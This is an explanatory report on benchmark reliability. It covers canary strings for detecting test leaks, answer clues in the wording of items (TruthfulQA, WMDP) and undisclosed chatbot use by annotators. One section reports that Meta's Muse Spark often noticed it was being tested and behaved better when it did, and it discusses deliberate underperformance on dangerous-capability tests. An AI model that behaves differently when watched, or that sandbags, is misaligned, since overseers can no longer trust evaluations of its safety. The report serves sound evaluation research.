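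Suppose a commissioner picks a random number from 000 to 999, gets 417, and adds the line "File code 417" to the test file. When a new model comes out, the commissioner computes the probability the model assigns to the line with each of the 1,000 possible codes, then ranks the codes from most to least probable. If the model was not trained on the line, 417 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first and a 1 in 100 chance of ranking in the top ten.

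The chance that an accusation is wrong depends not only on the 1 in 1,000 chance that a clean model ranks 417 first, but also on how common leaks are and how many of them the test catches. Suppose one model in a hundred has trained on the file, and half of those rank 417 first. Out of 100,000 models, 1,000 have trained on the file and 500 of them are flagged, but about 99 of the 99,000 clean models are flagged too, so about one flagged model in six is clean. The commissioner can reduce these false accusations by planting a second, independent three-digit code. Testing it takes only another 1,000 calculations, and the chance that a clean model ranks both codes first is one in a million.

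Researchers often report the ranking as an exposure score:

exposure = log₂ N − log₂ (rank)

With 1,000 candidates, a string ranked first has an exposure of about 10, and a string ranked 500th has an exposure of 1. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, gives an expected exposure of about 1 when the model has memorised nothing. The maximum exposure depends on the number of candidates, so results from tests with different numbers aren't directly comparable.

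The guarantee holds only if the commissioner draws the string at random and the string does not affect any other text that the model trains on. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the second condition with Harry Potter. If J. K. Rowling had picked the hero's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne, a model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" in their text than to "Leo Osborne", because the web is full of articles about Harry Potter. The BIG-bench string has the same problem now that people quote it in blog posts. A commissioner who wants to trace leaks should therefore keep the string secret and put it where nobody will want to discuss it.

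These conditions are worth meeting because the usual alternative, an ordinary membership test, has no such guarantee. It checks whether a model predicts a text suspiciously well. To know how often that happens by chance, the tester would need a copy of the model trained without the text, which nobody outside the developer can make.

A tester without access to token probabilities can't rank the candidates but can ask the model for the code. A single answer from an unexposed model still has at most a 1-in-N chance of being right, but this test will miss more leaks than ranking would. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) points out that comparing likelihoods can reveal slight memorisation that doesn't show in the model's output, and that the model may never output even a code that ranks first.

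A negative result is weak evidence that nothing leaked. Exposure rises sharply with the number of times a model sees the canary in training, according to *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation. It also depends on how the model is trained. Carlini and colleagues used different settings to train two models to nearly the same accuracy, and one model memorised a canary much better than the other. With one of the settings, nine occurrences were enough for the researchers to extract it. A commissioner should therefore put the canary beside every item instead of once at the top of the file. A leak of 1,000 items would then contain 1,000 copies, and someone who posted just a few items would be more likely to include the canary.

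### A different string in each vendor's copy

If every vendor receives the same string, a positive test shows that something leaked but not whose copy it came from. Giving each copy its own code can help trace the leak. Suppose one vendor annotates the items, another translates them and a third hosts the test, and their copies contain the codes 417, 052 and 893. If a new model ranks 052 first among the 1,000 candidates, the translator's copy has probably leaked. Testing three codes on each model instead of one raises the chance of a false alarm from 1 in 1,000 to at most 3 in 1,000.

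The code shows which copy leaked, but not who leaked it. An employee of the translator may have sold the file, a subcontractor may have posted it by accident, or a thief may have broken into the translator's systems. The commissioner's own staff could also have leaked it if they kept a duplicate of the file they sent. Because leaks can start with the commissioner, its master copy should have a fourth code. *Attestream* (2026), a design for selling data streams, pairs each marked copy with a delivery record that both sides sign, so a recipient can't easily deny having received it.

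Vendors who compare copies will notice that the codes differ and can delete them. Owners of valuable databases face the same problem, and *NCorr-FP* (2025) addresses it with Tardos codes, which spread a long sequence of small marks through each copy. Recipients who combine copies can mix the marks but can't easily work out which mixture would keep all of them from being accused. The owner scores every recipient on how well their marks match the leaked copy and accuses those who score above a threshold.

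This works when the owner has the leaked file. A commissioner may have only a model that trained on it, and recovering hundreds of small marks from a model is much harder than ranking one code. *From Compression to Accountability* (2026) traces copies through the models trained on them by giving each user's dataset a distinct pattern of small changes. But it deals with distilled datasets, which are small synthetic sets that replace a model's normal training data. A leaked benchmark would be a tiny part of a language model's training data, so the same approach may not work.

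### How the marks get lost

Ordinary processing of web pages doesn't seem to destroy many strings. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) measured this for a different purpose, tracing AI agents to their owners. Most text-extraction methods kept almost all of the visible strings planted in a page. Fewer survived when a language model did the extracting, but each string still got through more than 60% of the time.

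Rephrasing is a bigger problem because someone who rewrites or translates an item will normally leave out the string, as will a contractor who writes a similar question from memory. Canary strings are therefore weakest against resale and reuse, the leaks most specific to outsourcing. They also do little about items that reach a developer during testing. The tester normally sends the prompt without the string, partly because including it could let the model detect the test.

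Some leaked data keeps its canary string, but the developer does nothing about it. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that canary strings work only if developers know about them and respond to them. Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023), in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, suggest putting public test data in a password-protected archive and publishing the password next to it. People can open the archive but a web crawler won't read the items, so this precaution doesn't depend on developers. Vendors have to read the items to work on them, however, so encryption can't replace the string in their copies.

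A dishonest developer can delete the strings and train on the items, and a well-known string makes the items easier to find. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, this kind of filtering made agents less successful at hacking exercises. Their success rate fell from 46% to 27% when a filter removed everything that looked like an identifier, and to 9% when a filter looked specifically for the planted markers. Deleting canary strings from training data has no such drawback, because the strings teach a model nothing useful.

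Secret codes are harder to remove because the developer doesn't know what to search for, though a three-digit file code beside every item would still look odd. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) avoids odd strings by putting the mark in the wording. The owner generates several paraphrases of each document, using a different secret key each time to slightly bias the word choice, then publishes one version and keeps the others private. A model that hasn't trained on the public version should have no consistent preference for it, so a preference that holds across many documents is evidence that the model trained on the public versions.

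A commissioner could send each vendor a different paraphrase, but would first have to check that all versions were equally difficult and, for a behaviour test, equally likely to make a model refuse. The signal may also be faint. Zhang and colleagues report that a watermark in the wording is detectable when as little as 5% of the training text carries it, but reworded benchmark questions made up only about 0.05% of Soofi S's training data.

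## Clues in the wording that give away the answer or the test

A model can also score too well on a test it has never seen if the wording of the items gives away the answers. Researchers call these clues annotation artifacts. They are patterns, left by the people or models who wrote the items, that let a model predict the answer without the intended skill. Searching the training data won't reveal them, because no test items have leaked into it.

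### How writers leave clues

Most artifacts come from saving effort. A contractor who is paid by the question and owes one right answer and three wrong ones will probably take care over the right one, which a reviewer will check, and dash off the others. The right answer then tends to be longer and more carefully qualified. If one person writes hundreds of items, the same habits turn up in all of them, and a shared template spreads its habits to everyone who uses it. Crowd-written data is prone to repetition, according to a survey of benchmark flaws by Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?*

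The classic case is SNLI, a set of sentence pairs from 2015. Crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Models then had to classify each sentence by comparing it with its caption. In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues hid the captions and trained a classifier on the workers' sentences alone. It was right about 67% of the time (cited in *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026), compared with about 33% for guessing. A quick way to write a false sentence is to negate something, so words like "nobody" gave many of the false ones away.

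Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) found that their models did better when the input included an ID for the worker who had written the item, and often did worse on items from workers who had written none of the training data. If a developer buys training data from the vendor that supplies the benchmark, the developer's model could score higher just because the same people wrote both, even if no benchmark item leaked.

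### Hiding the question

The usual way to look for artifacts is a partial-input check. For a multiple-choice test, the tester shows a model the options without the question, asks it to pick one, and compares its score with chance. Suppose the options alone give away the answer to a share s of the items, and the model guesses the rest. With n options per item, its expected score p is s + (1 − s)/n, which rearranges to

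s = (p − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

If a model scores 40% on four-option items with the question hidden, then s = (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.20, so a fifth of the items are answerable without the question. This estimate is rough because many clues rule out only one or two options. If the wording ruled out exactly one wrong option on every item, the model would score 33% and the formula would give 11%, although no item would be fully answerable.

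A model that ignores the content doesn't always score 25% either. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, ran the check on 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 29% on most of the bank with the question hidden. It had answered A 92% of the time, and A is the right answer more often than any other letter, so the score isn't necessarily a sign of a leak. The remedy is to ask each question four times, with the right option in a different position each time. A model that ignores the content will then average exactly 25%. Small tests also need a margin for luck, because a guesser can easily score 33% on 100 items or nearly 28% on 1,000.

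A model that sees only the answer options can score high by knowing the subject as well as by exploiting clumsy wording. One of the Ukrainian questions asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is "minor everyday transactions", and one of the wrong ones is "various everyday transactions". Anyone who knows the civil code will recognise the first as the real legal phrase without reading the question. Always picking the longest option scored only 28% on this exam, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38% without the questions, so it was probably recognising plausible law.

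A model that can pick the right answers with the question hidden does not necessarily use the same clues in a normal test. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that a model may ignore a shortcut once it can see the question. A high score with the question hidden therefore shows that the normal score could be inflated, but not by how much.

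### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA was designed for written answers. It included several rewordings of many right and wrong answers so that graders would recognise more responses. Its multiple-choice version reused these answers as options, and the rewordings became clues. If only one option is right, two options that mean the same thing must both be wrong.

*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that many TruthfulQA questions can be answered correctly from the answer options alone. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, and Mark Kurzeja hid the questions and had a language model apply two rules to the options: eliminate any option that implies another one, and look for the odd one out. Their program then guessed among the options left by whichever rule left fewer. It got two thirds of 256 questions right, compared with 22% for random guessing and 60% for GPT-4 at its release. They estimated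 that perfect use of the two rules would score 79.6%, though Turner has since said this may be slightly too high.

The makers responded with a new version, described in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025), that gives each question one right and one wrong option, which they matched by hand for length and format where they could. They also argued that scores on the old version were probably valid, because nearly all models did better on the new one, so the extra options can't have helped much. This is weak evidence. Guessing gets 50% with two options and about 22% on the old version, so most models would do better on the new version even if they had exploited the old one.

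The new version has clues of its own. Namjoo and colleagues described each answer with six numbers, including its length, how much it hedges and how many negations it contains. Using only these numbers, a simple classifier told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Negation was the best clue. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false answers. Some of this difference comes from the subject matter, since the honest answer to a question about a misconception is often "No".

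Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model on half of the option pairs in the new version, without the questions, and it scored 83% on the other half. But a language model contains some factual knowledge, so it can reject a false statement without seeing the question. The six-number classifier has no such knowledge, so its 68.9% is better evidence of clues from style alone.

### WMDP

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found similar clues in WMDP's biology questions. The study examined whether removing texts about dangerous biology from the training data keeps a model ignorant of it, which requires a test that an ignorant model would fail. But a model can score 46% on these questions by always choosing the longest option. Experts had checked the questions, but someone checking whether an answer is correct has little reason to compare its length with that of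 the other options.

The researchers then showed three open models only the options, and the models scored 55%, 51% and 50%. The best of them, Llama 3.3 70B, probably hadn't memorised the answers, because its reported training data ends about three months before WMDP came out. By the formula above, its score implies that about 40% of the questions are answerable from the options. All three models were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If they had guessed independently, they would all have been right on about 20.

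O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a cleaner test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from three 6.9-billion-parameter models that they trained from scratch.

| Training data | All questions | The 405 removed | The 868 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter for dangerous biology | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weaker filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

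The strong filter lowered the score by 24 points on the removed questions and by less than 9 on the others. If style alone gave away the answers to the removed questions, taking biology out of the training data would hardly have lowered the score on them. Some must be answerable from the options because the right option is a true statement about biology, such as a correct description of how a flu virus copies its genome. Removing these questions from the test therefore discards some real evidence of knowledge. But the filtered model still got 49% on the removed questions, nearly twice the chance rate, so style probably helped as well.

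The researchers also made a version that doesn't list the options. It measures the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own, adjusted for length, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. The unfiltered model's score fell to 36.3%. This version has only 1,076 questions, because the other 197 make no sense without a list of options.

Like leaked items, these clues raise a weak model's score much more than a strong one's. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) lists scores of 88% to 90% on WMDP's biology questions for three leading models, so clues can't account for much of those scores. Clues matter more when a developer wants to show that a small or filtered model lacks this knowledge.

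### Prompts that look like tests

Wording can also reveal that a prompt is part of a test. The model may then behave differently, even though the wording doesn't give away the answer. Developers can sometimes see this happening in the reasoning that many models write out before they reply.

In April 2026 Meta published results from an automatic classifier run on the reasoning of its model Muse Spark. The classifier found suspicion of a test in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% of samples from Meta's internal ones. A later chapter of the same report gives 17.6% and 1.0%, which is closer to the averages of the rates listed for individual benchmarks. The highest rate was 36%, on DeceptionBench, which measures whether a model deceives people. In one sample, Muse Spark's reasoning described the prompt as "a classic ethical dilemma prompt testing AI alignment". Apollo Research, an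 outside testing organisation, found more awareness of being tested in Muse Spark than in any model it had tested before.

Meta offers two explanations for the gap. Muse Spark may have read about the public benchmarks during training, or the internal scenarios may be more realistic. A commissioner would want to know which, because keeping the tests secret would solve the first problem, while the second would require better-written scenarios. The subject matter could also explain part of the gap. The public tests include invitations to lie and cheat, while the internal ones cover flattery and unclear requests, which are common in ordinary use.

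Many safety benchmarks probably have recognisable wording. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 they reviewed test known risks with preset triggers, such as sentence templates and fixed jailbreak prompts. A vendor that produces thousands of variants from a few seed prompts would make the wording even easier to recognise.

Commissioners use behaviour tests to predict what a model will do for ordinary users. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, it will look safer than it is. Meta compared samples in which Muse Spark suspected a test with samples in which it didn't. It found a significant difference on three of 20 evaluations, and on all three the model behaved better when it suspected a test. On AbstentionBench, which includes questions that have no answer, the model correctly declined to answer 82% of the time when it suspected a test and 57% of the time when it didn't.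 Suspicion appeared in only 8.5% of those samples, so even if it caused the whole difference, it added 2 points to the overall score. If suspicion were as common as on DeceptionBench, the same difference would add 9 points.

These estimates could be too high or too low. An obviously unanswerable question is easy both to recognise as a test and to decline, so suspicion may not have caused the better behaviour. But a model can also suspect a test without writing that down, and Meta's classifier would miss those cases.

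A model that recognises a dangerous-capability test could deliberately underperform to look less dangerous. On its internal tests of this kind, Meta found almost no sign that Muse Spark suspected it was being tested, and no good evidence that it had underperformed on purpose.

Before accepting a vendor's prompts, a commissioner could check for recognisable wording by mixing them with real user prompts on similar subjects and asking several models which ones came from a test. If the models did much better than chance, the vendor would have to rewrite the prompts. MLCommons had volunteers judge whether AILuminate's prompts were realistic, but a person reading 50 prompts may not notice a pattern that a model has learned from thousands.

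### Remedies and their side effects

The best-studied remedy for answer clues is adversarial filtering. A classifier predicts the answers from partial input, and researchers delete the items it predicts most easily. The best-known method, AFLite, uses many simple classifiers based on embeddings. Namjoo and colleagues instead used their six style measures, and put deleted items back when doing so didn't restore the clues. They kept 476 of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs, and their classifier's accuracy fell from 68.9% to 52.2%. When AFLite cut the test to the same size, the classifier still scored 58.1%. The comparison favours the new method, though, because that method removes exactly the clues the classifier uses.

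In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers built truth classifiers on nine language models, training each one on the full TruthfulQA and then on the cleaned version. They tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the style of a true one. Five of the nine did significantly better after training on the cleaned version. The accuracy of the one built on Llama 3.2 3B rose from 27% to 45%, still below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was probably still relying on style.

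Filtering removed 40% of TruthfulQA's items, which makes every score less precise. It also changed the ranking of 14 open models somewhat, but removing the same number of items at random changed the ranking more in 8% of trials.

A bigger problem is that questions filtered with one model may still give away their answers to a better one. Ovcharov dropped every exam question that Claude Haiku 4.5 had answered correctly in at least five of eight attempts without seeing the question. On the 8,128 that remained, Haiku scored 20% with the question hidden, but GPT-5.6 scored 52%. Fourteen of the 18 other models scored close to chance, and the four that didn't were all from leading developers. The cleaned WMDP questions may have the same weakness, since the three models O'Brien and colleagues used to filter them are far behind today's best.

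A commissioner should therefore repeat the check with the strongest model it can get. But if that is a commercial model, the check sends every option to the model's developer, which is itself a leak. Running an open model on the commissioner's own computers avoids this, though an open model may miss clues that a stronger one would find.

Removing the options gets rid of these clues. Chandak and colleagues recommend having the model write its own answer, which a second model compares with the reference answer. On a set of mathematics problems, even a small model made this comparison almost perfectly. But the questions have to be specific enough to have one right answer, and a wrong reference answer will still produce a wrong score. Another approach is to put the content in the question. In LEXam, a set of law exams, the question lists several statements and the options are just combinations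 such as "i and iii". Models that saw only those options scored no better than chance.

Hiring more writers dilutes each person's habits, but it won't help if their instructions all encourage the same shortcut. SNLI had many writers, and they still overused "nobody". More writers also means more people who could leak the items. A cheaper step is to have the vendor label each item with an anonymous writer ID, so the commissioner can check whether a model does unusually well on one person's questions.

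Rewriting the wrong options keeps the items but can reverse the clue. When Ovcharov tried it, accuracy without the question fell to 16.8%, well below chance, because the new wrong options looked more plausible than the right one. Ovcharov considers the reversed clue just as exploitable, but that seems too strong, since a model that avoided its first choice and guessed among the other three would score only about 28%. Rewriting also creates new text that somebody has to check, and Gevers and colleagues warn that even small edits can change the correct answer.

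Using a language model to write the answer options is cheap, but it can add clues because the model has its own style. MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, used GPT-4 Turbo to increase the number of options from four to ten. When Chandak and colleagues trained a classifier on the options alone, it scored 41% on MMLU-Pro and 39% on the original four-option test, even though adding options should make guessing harder.

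## Annotations written by AI models instead of people

MMLU-Pro used a language model to write answer options, and users of the test can find that out. An annotator who pastes a test item into a chatbot and submits the reply as their own judgement is also using a model, but secretly. Even if the label is just as good, the commissioner has paid for a person's judgement and doesn't know which labels came from a model, or which model's mistakes to look for. The annotator has also leaked a confidential item to the chatbot's developer.

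Readers can at least judge the risk when a paper discloses that a model did the annotation. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), which studies whether a model's internal state predicts that its reasoning will succeed, used GPT-4o mini to mark most answers as right or wrong. For the first model studied, paid master's students marked the test set and agreed with GPT-4o mini on 91% to 95% of answers. For the second model, GPT-4o mini marked every answer, and the paper advises caution about those results.

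### Contractors dismissed for using AI

The most detailed recent account of undisclosed AI use is Cox (2026), *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by the news site 404 Media in September. Cox obtained internal documents and interviewed three contractors who worked on projects to improve OpenAI's models. Some of these projects have more than ten thousand contractors.

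One document contains instructions for reviewers, who are contractors that check other contractors' work. Reviewers may not use AI, not even Grammarly or AI translation. They may not use GPTZero or any other AI detector either, because the detectors are unreliable. Instead, they should judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work. They should not tell the contractor what made them suspicious, since that would help the contractor hide AI use next time.

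Reviewers look for repetitive words, too many em dashes and very fast work. Contractors also post examples in Slack channels and ask each other whether AI wrote them. Two of Cox's sources said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor who admitted using it shared an apparent termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Two sources worked for Mercor, which told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

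The account concerns training data, not benchmarks, and it gives no rate. It is still relevant because Mercor also sells evaluation work, and contractors on both kinds of project can save time in the same way. Reviewers who look for signs such as em dashes would also miss a lot. A contractor who asks a chatbot which of two responses is better, waits a minute and clicks on its choice leaves no text for them to check.

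### Estimates of how many annotators do it

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made the first estimate of how often crowd workers use AI models to do their work, about half a year after ChatGPT came out. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, a dollar for each summary of a medical abstract. They trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones people had written before ChatGPT existed. It attributed 15 to 21 of the 46 new summaries (33% to 46%) to a model, depending on the confidence threshold. With so few summaries, the uncertainty range is 20% to 61%. The task was also tempting to hand off, since summarising is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot.

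Later estimates vary widely. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro et al., 2023), a follow-up study, estimated that about a third of 168 workers on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research, had used a language model. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute opinion survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025, and flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (84%) for AI use. They also flagged anyone who ticked a box to say they had used AI, so some of the 41 may have been clicking at random.

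*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) surveyed researchers instead of workers. Of 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed responses written by a model. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, the figure was 60%. These figures don't measure the share of responses written by a model, and they probably miss cases that nobody noticed. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

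None of these studies measured safety labelling or the vetted experts that vendors advertise. But they suggest that the rate depends heavily on where the annotators come from, which the vendor usually decides.

### When the answer key comes from a model

If a chatbot writes some of the reference answers, its mistakes become part of the answer key, and models that make the same mistakes get credit for them. Let q be the share of labels that a model wrote, a the tested model's accuracy against correct labels, and g the share of the model-written labels it agrees with. If the other labels are correct and the model-written ones are spread randomly over the test, then

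observed score = (1 − q)a + qg

With q = 0.3, a = 0.70 and g = 0.90, the score is 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.76, which is 6 points too high.

The tested model in this example must be very similar to the one that wrote the labels. If a model answers 70% of items correctly but agrees with 90% of the labels, at most 80% of the labels can be correct, and the model must repeat at least two thirds of the mistakes in them.

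For less similar models, g can also be lower than a. Where a label is correct, the tested model's score doesn't change. Where a label is wrong, the tested model gains a point by making the same mistake and loses one by giving the right answer. Suppose it also fails a share v of the items with wrong labels, and when it does, it picks the same wrong answer with probability r. The wrong labels raise its score if vr is greater than 1 − v, which means

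v > 1 / (1 + r)

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. If this rate, r, is 0.6, wrong labels raise the tested model's score when it also gets more than 62.5% of the mislabelled items wrong. This will often happen if the tested model is weaker than the labelling model, but not if it is much stronger.

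When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models, they found that the key overrated models less accurate than the one that wrote it, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. Using a different company's model to write the key doesn't fully solve the problem, because accurate models tend to make the same mistakes even when different companies built them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that on a test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

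On a dangerous-capability test, labels written by a less accurate chatbot make the strongest models look less dangerous than they are. Suppose a chatbot with 85% accuracy wrote 30% of the labels, and the tested model is 95% accurate. If the tested model correctly answers two thirds of the questions the chatbot got wrong, and gives the chatbot's wrong answer on 60% of the rest, it agrees with 88% of the chatbot's labels and its score drops from 95% to about 93%. The error is small but falsely reassuring, and it grows with the share of labels the chatbot wrote.

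In a behaviour test like AILuminate, the tested model doesn't choose among labels, so the harm would come through the grading models, which are trained on annotators' verdicts. If annotators copied those verdicts from a chatbot, the graders would learn the chatbot's interpretation of the policy. Testing the graders against more verdicts from the same annotators would then overstate how well the graders match human judgement. Each verdict has only two possible values, so two models that both misjudge an item always agree (r = 1). Wrong labels therefore raise a grader's measured accuracy if it misjudges more than half of the mislabelled items.

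Some benchmark makers openly use model-written answers and argue that this does little harm. The *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) uses reference answers written by GPT-5 Mini and argues that errors in them affect all models equally and so don't distort rankings. Kim and colleagues' results contradict this. The paper also argues that GPT-5 Mini shares no training pipeline with the tested models, but one of those is GPT-5, from the same company. The paper checks for wrong reference answers by counting the cases where small models beat leading ones, and reports fewer than one in a thousand. This count would miss every mistake that the leading models share with GPT-5 Mini.

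### An experiment with suggested labels

A model's mistakes can enter the data even when annotators don't copy its answers outright. Many annotation tools now show a model's suggestion and ask a person to approve or change it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators from Prolific that measured how this affects the labels. The researchers published their hypotheses in advance.

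The annotators read excerpts from recorded community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and tagged each with whichever of 20 labels applied, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people tagged each of 200 excerpts, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked without help. A second saw a list of "suggested tags" from GPT-4, a third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and a fourth saw GPT-4's choices already highlighted. The researchers repeated the second condition with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, and again with GPT-4 on conversations from Boston.

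When annotators could not see GPT-4's suggested labels, a majority chose only 40% of them. When they could see the suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, and telling them that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. All five annotators agreed with 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions and with 38% when the labels were already highlighted. A commissioner who judged quality by agreement among annotators would have seen the higher agreement as an improvement.

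The researchers then scored the models against the labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels from people working alone and 0.79 against those from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when people had seen its suggestions. Each model's answers were the same in both comparisons. Llama also scored 0.62 when GPT-4's labels were used as the answer key, even though the two models come from different companies.

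GPT-4's suggestions also changed what the annotations appeared to show about the conversations. Annotators working alone found four excerpts in which people based their vaccination decisions on data, while those given the suggestions found 19.

Some of the assisted labels may have been better, since someone choosing from 20 labels can easily overlook one, and no expert had settled which labels were right. The assisted groups felt more confident and did about as well as the others on questions that checked whether they understood the task. But their labels shifted so far towards each model's that a score based on them is a poor measure of how well that model agrees with people who label independently. Assistance is usually justified as a way to save time, but the assisted annotators were no faster. They spent 66 to 91 seconds on each New York excerpt, compared with 54 without help, although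 this included an extra question about the quality of the suggestions.

The participants were crowd workers doing a subjective task, and Schroeder and colleagues note that experts might resist suggestions more. Deciding whether a chatbot's reply breaks a hazard policy also depends partly on judgement, so suggestions probably have a similar effect there, but Schroeder and colleagues did not test this.

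### When model labels are good enough

A declared and tested model may well be a better annotator than a bored worker on Mechanical Turk. According to *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025), recent studies found that models match or beat crowd workers on many language tasks, though mostly on simple labelling. In the follow-up study on Prolific, the summaries that the classifier labelled as model-written kept 40% of the essential keywords, compared with 31% for the others.

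The evidence is weaker for specialised work. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models with experts on 1,000 items from finance, law and biomedicine. Four general models, including GPT-4o, matched the experts' labels 64% to 69% of the time on average, with accuracy ranging from 43% on one legal dataset to 87% on another. Today's models would very likely do better. But the models that safety benchmarks test have also improved, and a dangerous-capability test needs labels that are more accurate than the strongest model it tests.

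Human labels can also be unreliable. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) found too little agreement to trust either people's or models' labels when tagging evaluative language. It recommends checking the model against human-labelled examples for every new task.

Even labels that are mostly right can lead to a wrong conclusion. For *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models produce 13 million labels for 37 annotation tasks from 21 social science datasets. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether British Conservative manifestos are further right on economics than Labour ones, and compared each result with the one from human labels. The best models' labels led to the wrong statistical conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and the smallest models' labels for about 50%. Missing a real difference was more common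 than finding a false one. The risk of a wrong conclusion was highest, approaching 70%, for results near the threshold for statistical significance.

Those percentages come from social science and won't carry over directly to safety tests. But claiming that one chatbot breaks the rules less often than another also means comparing two groups of labelled texts, and developers care most about that comparison when the two chatbots are close. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) cites a similar result from research on search engines. Automatic and human assessments ranked 75 systems in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.89, but the correlation was only 0.51 for the top 20.

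In Baumann and colleagues' study, researchers using 100 human labels and no model labels found a difference that didn't exist about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when they combined human and model labels without a statistical correction. But a small human sample can miss real differences. A commissioner could therefore let a vendor use a named model for most labels, as long as people label a random sample without using the model and the benchmark doesn't rank that model or its close relatives.

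### Detecting undisclosed use

That arrangement fails if the people labelling the random sample also secretly use a chatbot. The table compares ways to detect this, using results from both 2023 studies by Veselovsky and colleagues, work by Xu and Malkin, and *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025).

| Method | Measured performance | Works on tick-box labels? | Cost to annotators |
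|---|---|---|---|
| General text detector | GPTZero caught 6 of 10 ChatGPT summaries | No | Accusations that are hard to disprove |
| Detector trained for one task | 97–99% accurate on ChatGPT summaries | No | Accusations that are hard to disprove |
| Copy-and-paste log | True error rate unknown | Partly | Recording of everything they type on the page |
| Count of switches to other windows | 80% accurate, but F1 only 0.55 | Yes | Suspicion of people who look things up |
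| Agreement with other annotators beyond a chatbot's labels | Ranks an honest annotator above a cheat 85–94% of the time | Yes | No surveillance |
| Screen recording | No measured error rate | Yes | Exposure of whatever is on the screen |

The document that Cox obtained bans detectors, which makes sense given GPTZero's result. A custom detector did much better in 2023, but it only had to recognise one company's chatbot on 16 abstracts, and workers can now choose from many models. Neither kind of detector can identify AI use when a label is a single click.

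Copy-and-paste logs are useful for detecting AI use. Xu and Malkin flagged people who had copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or who had pasted something into every open question. A single copy or paste isn't enough to flag someone, since 31% of responses involved at least one. The researchers had no independent record of who had used AI, so they couldn't measure how often these rules were wrong. Someone can evade the rules by giving a chatbot a photo of the screen and clicking on the answer it suggests.

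Speed is a poor clue to whether an annotator used AI, although reviewers of OpenAI's contractors use it, as did 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed model-written responses. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. The difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that AI users finish faster.

The method Zhang and colleagues propose looks the most promising for safety labels. The commissioner has a chatbot label the same items, then groups them by the chatbot's label. Within each group, the commissioner checks whether an annotator's labels match other annotators' labels more often for the same item than for different items. Suppose the chatbot labelled 100 comments as toxic. Careful annotators will disagree with some of those labels, and they will tend to disagree with the same ones. Someone who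 copied the chatbot will not show this pattern, because grouping the items has already accounted for the information in the chatbot's labels.

Zhang and colleagues tested this method on real labels for hateful, offensive and toxic comments and for preferences between chatbot responses, with simulated cheats mixed in. It did better on average than the older methods they tried. But the simulated cheats made up at most a fifth of the annotators and copied every answer from the same model the researchers used in their check. Real cheats may mix answers from several chatbots with their own judgement. The method also requires each annotator to label many items that others label too.

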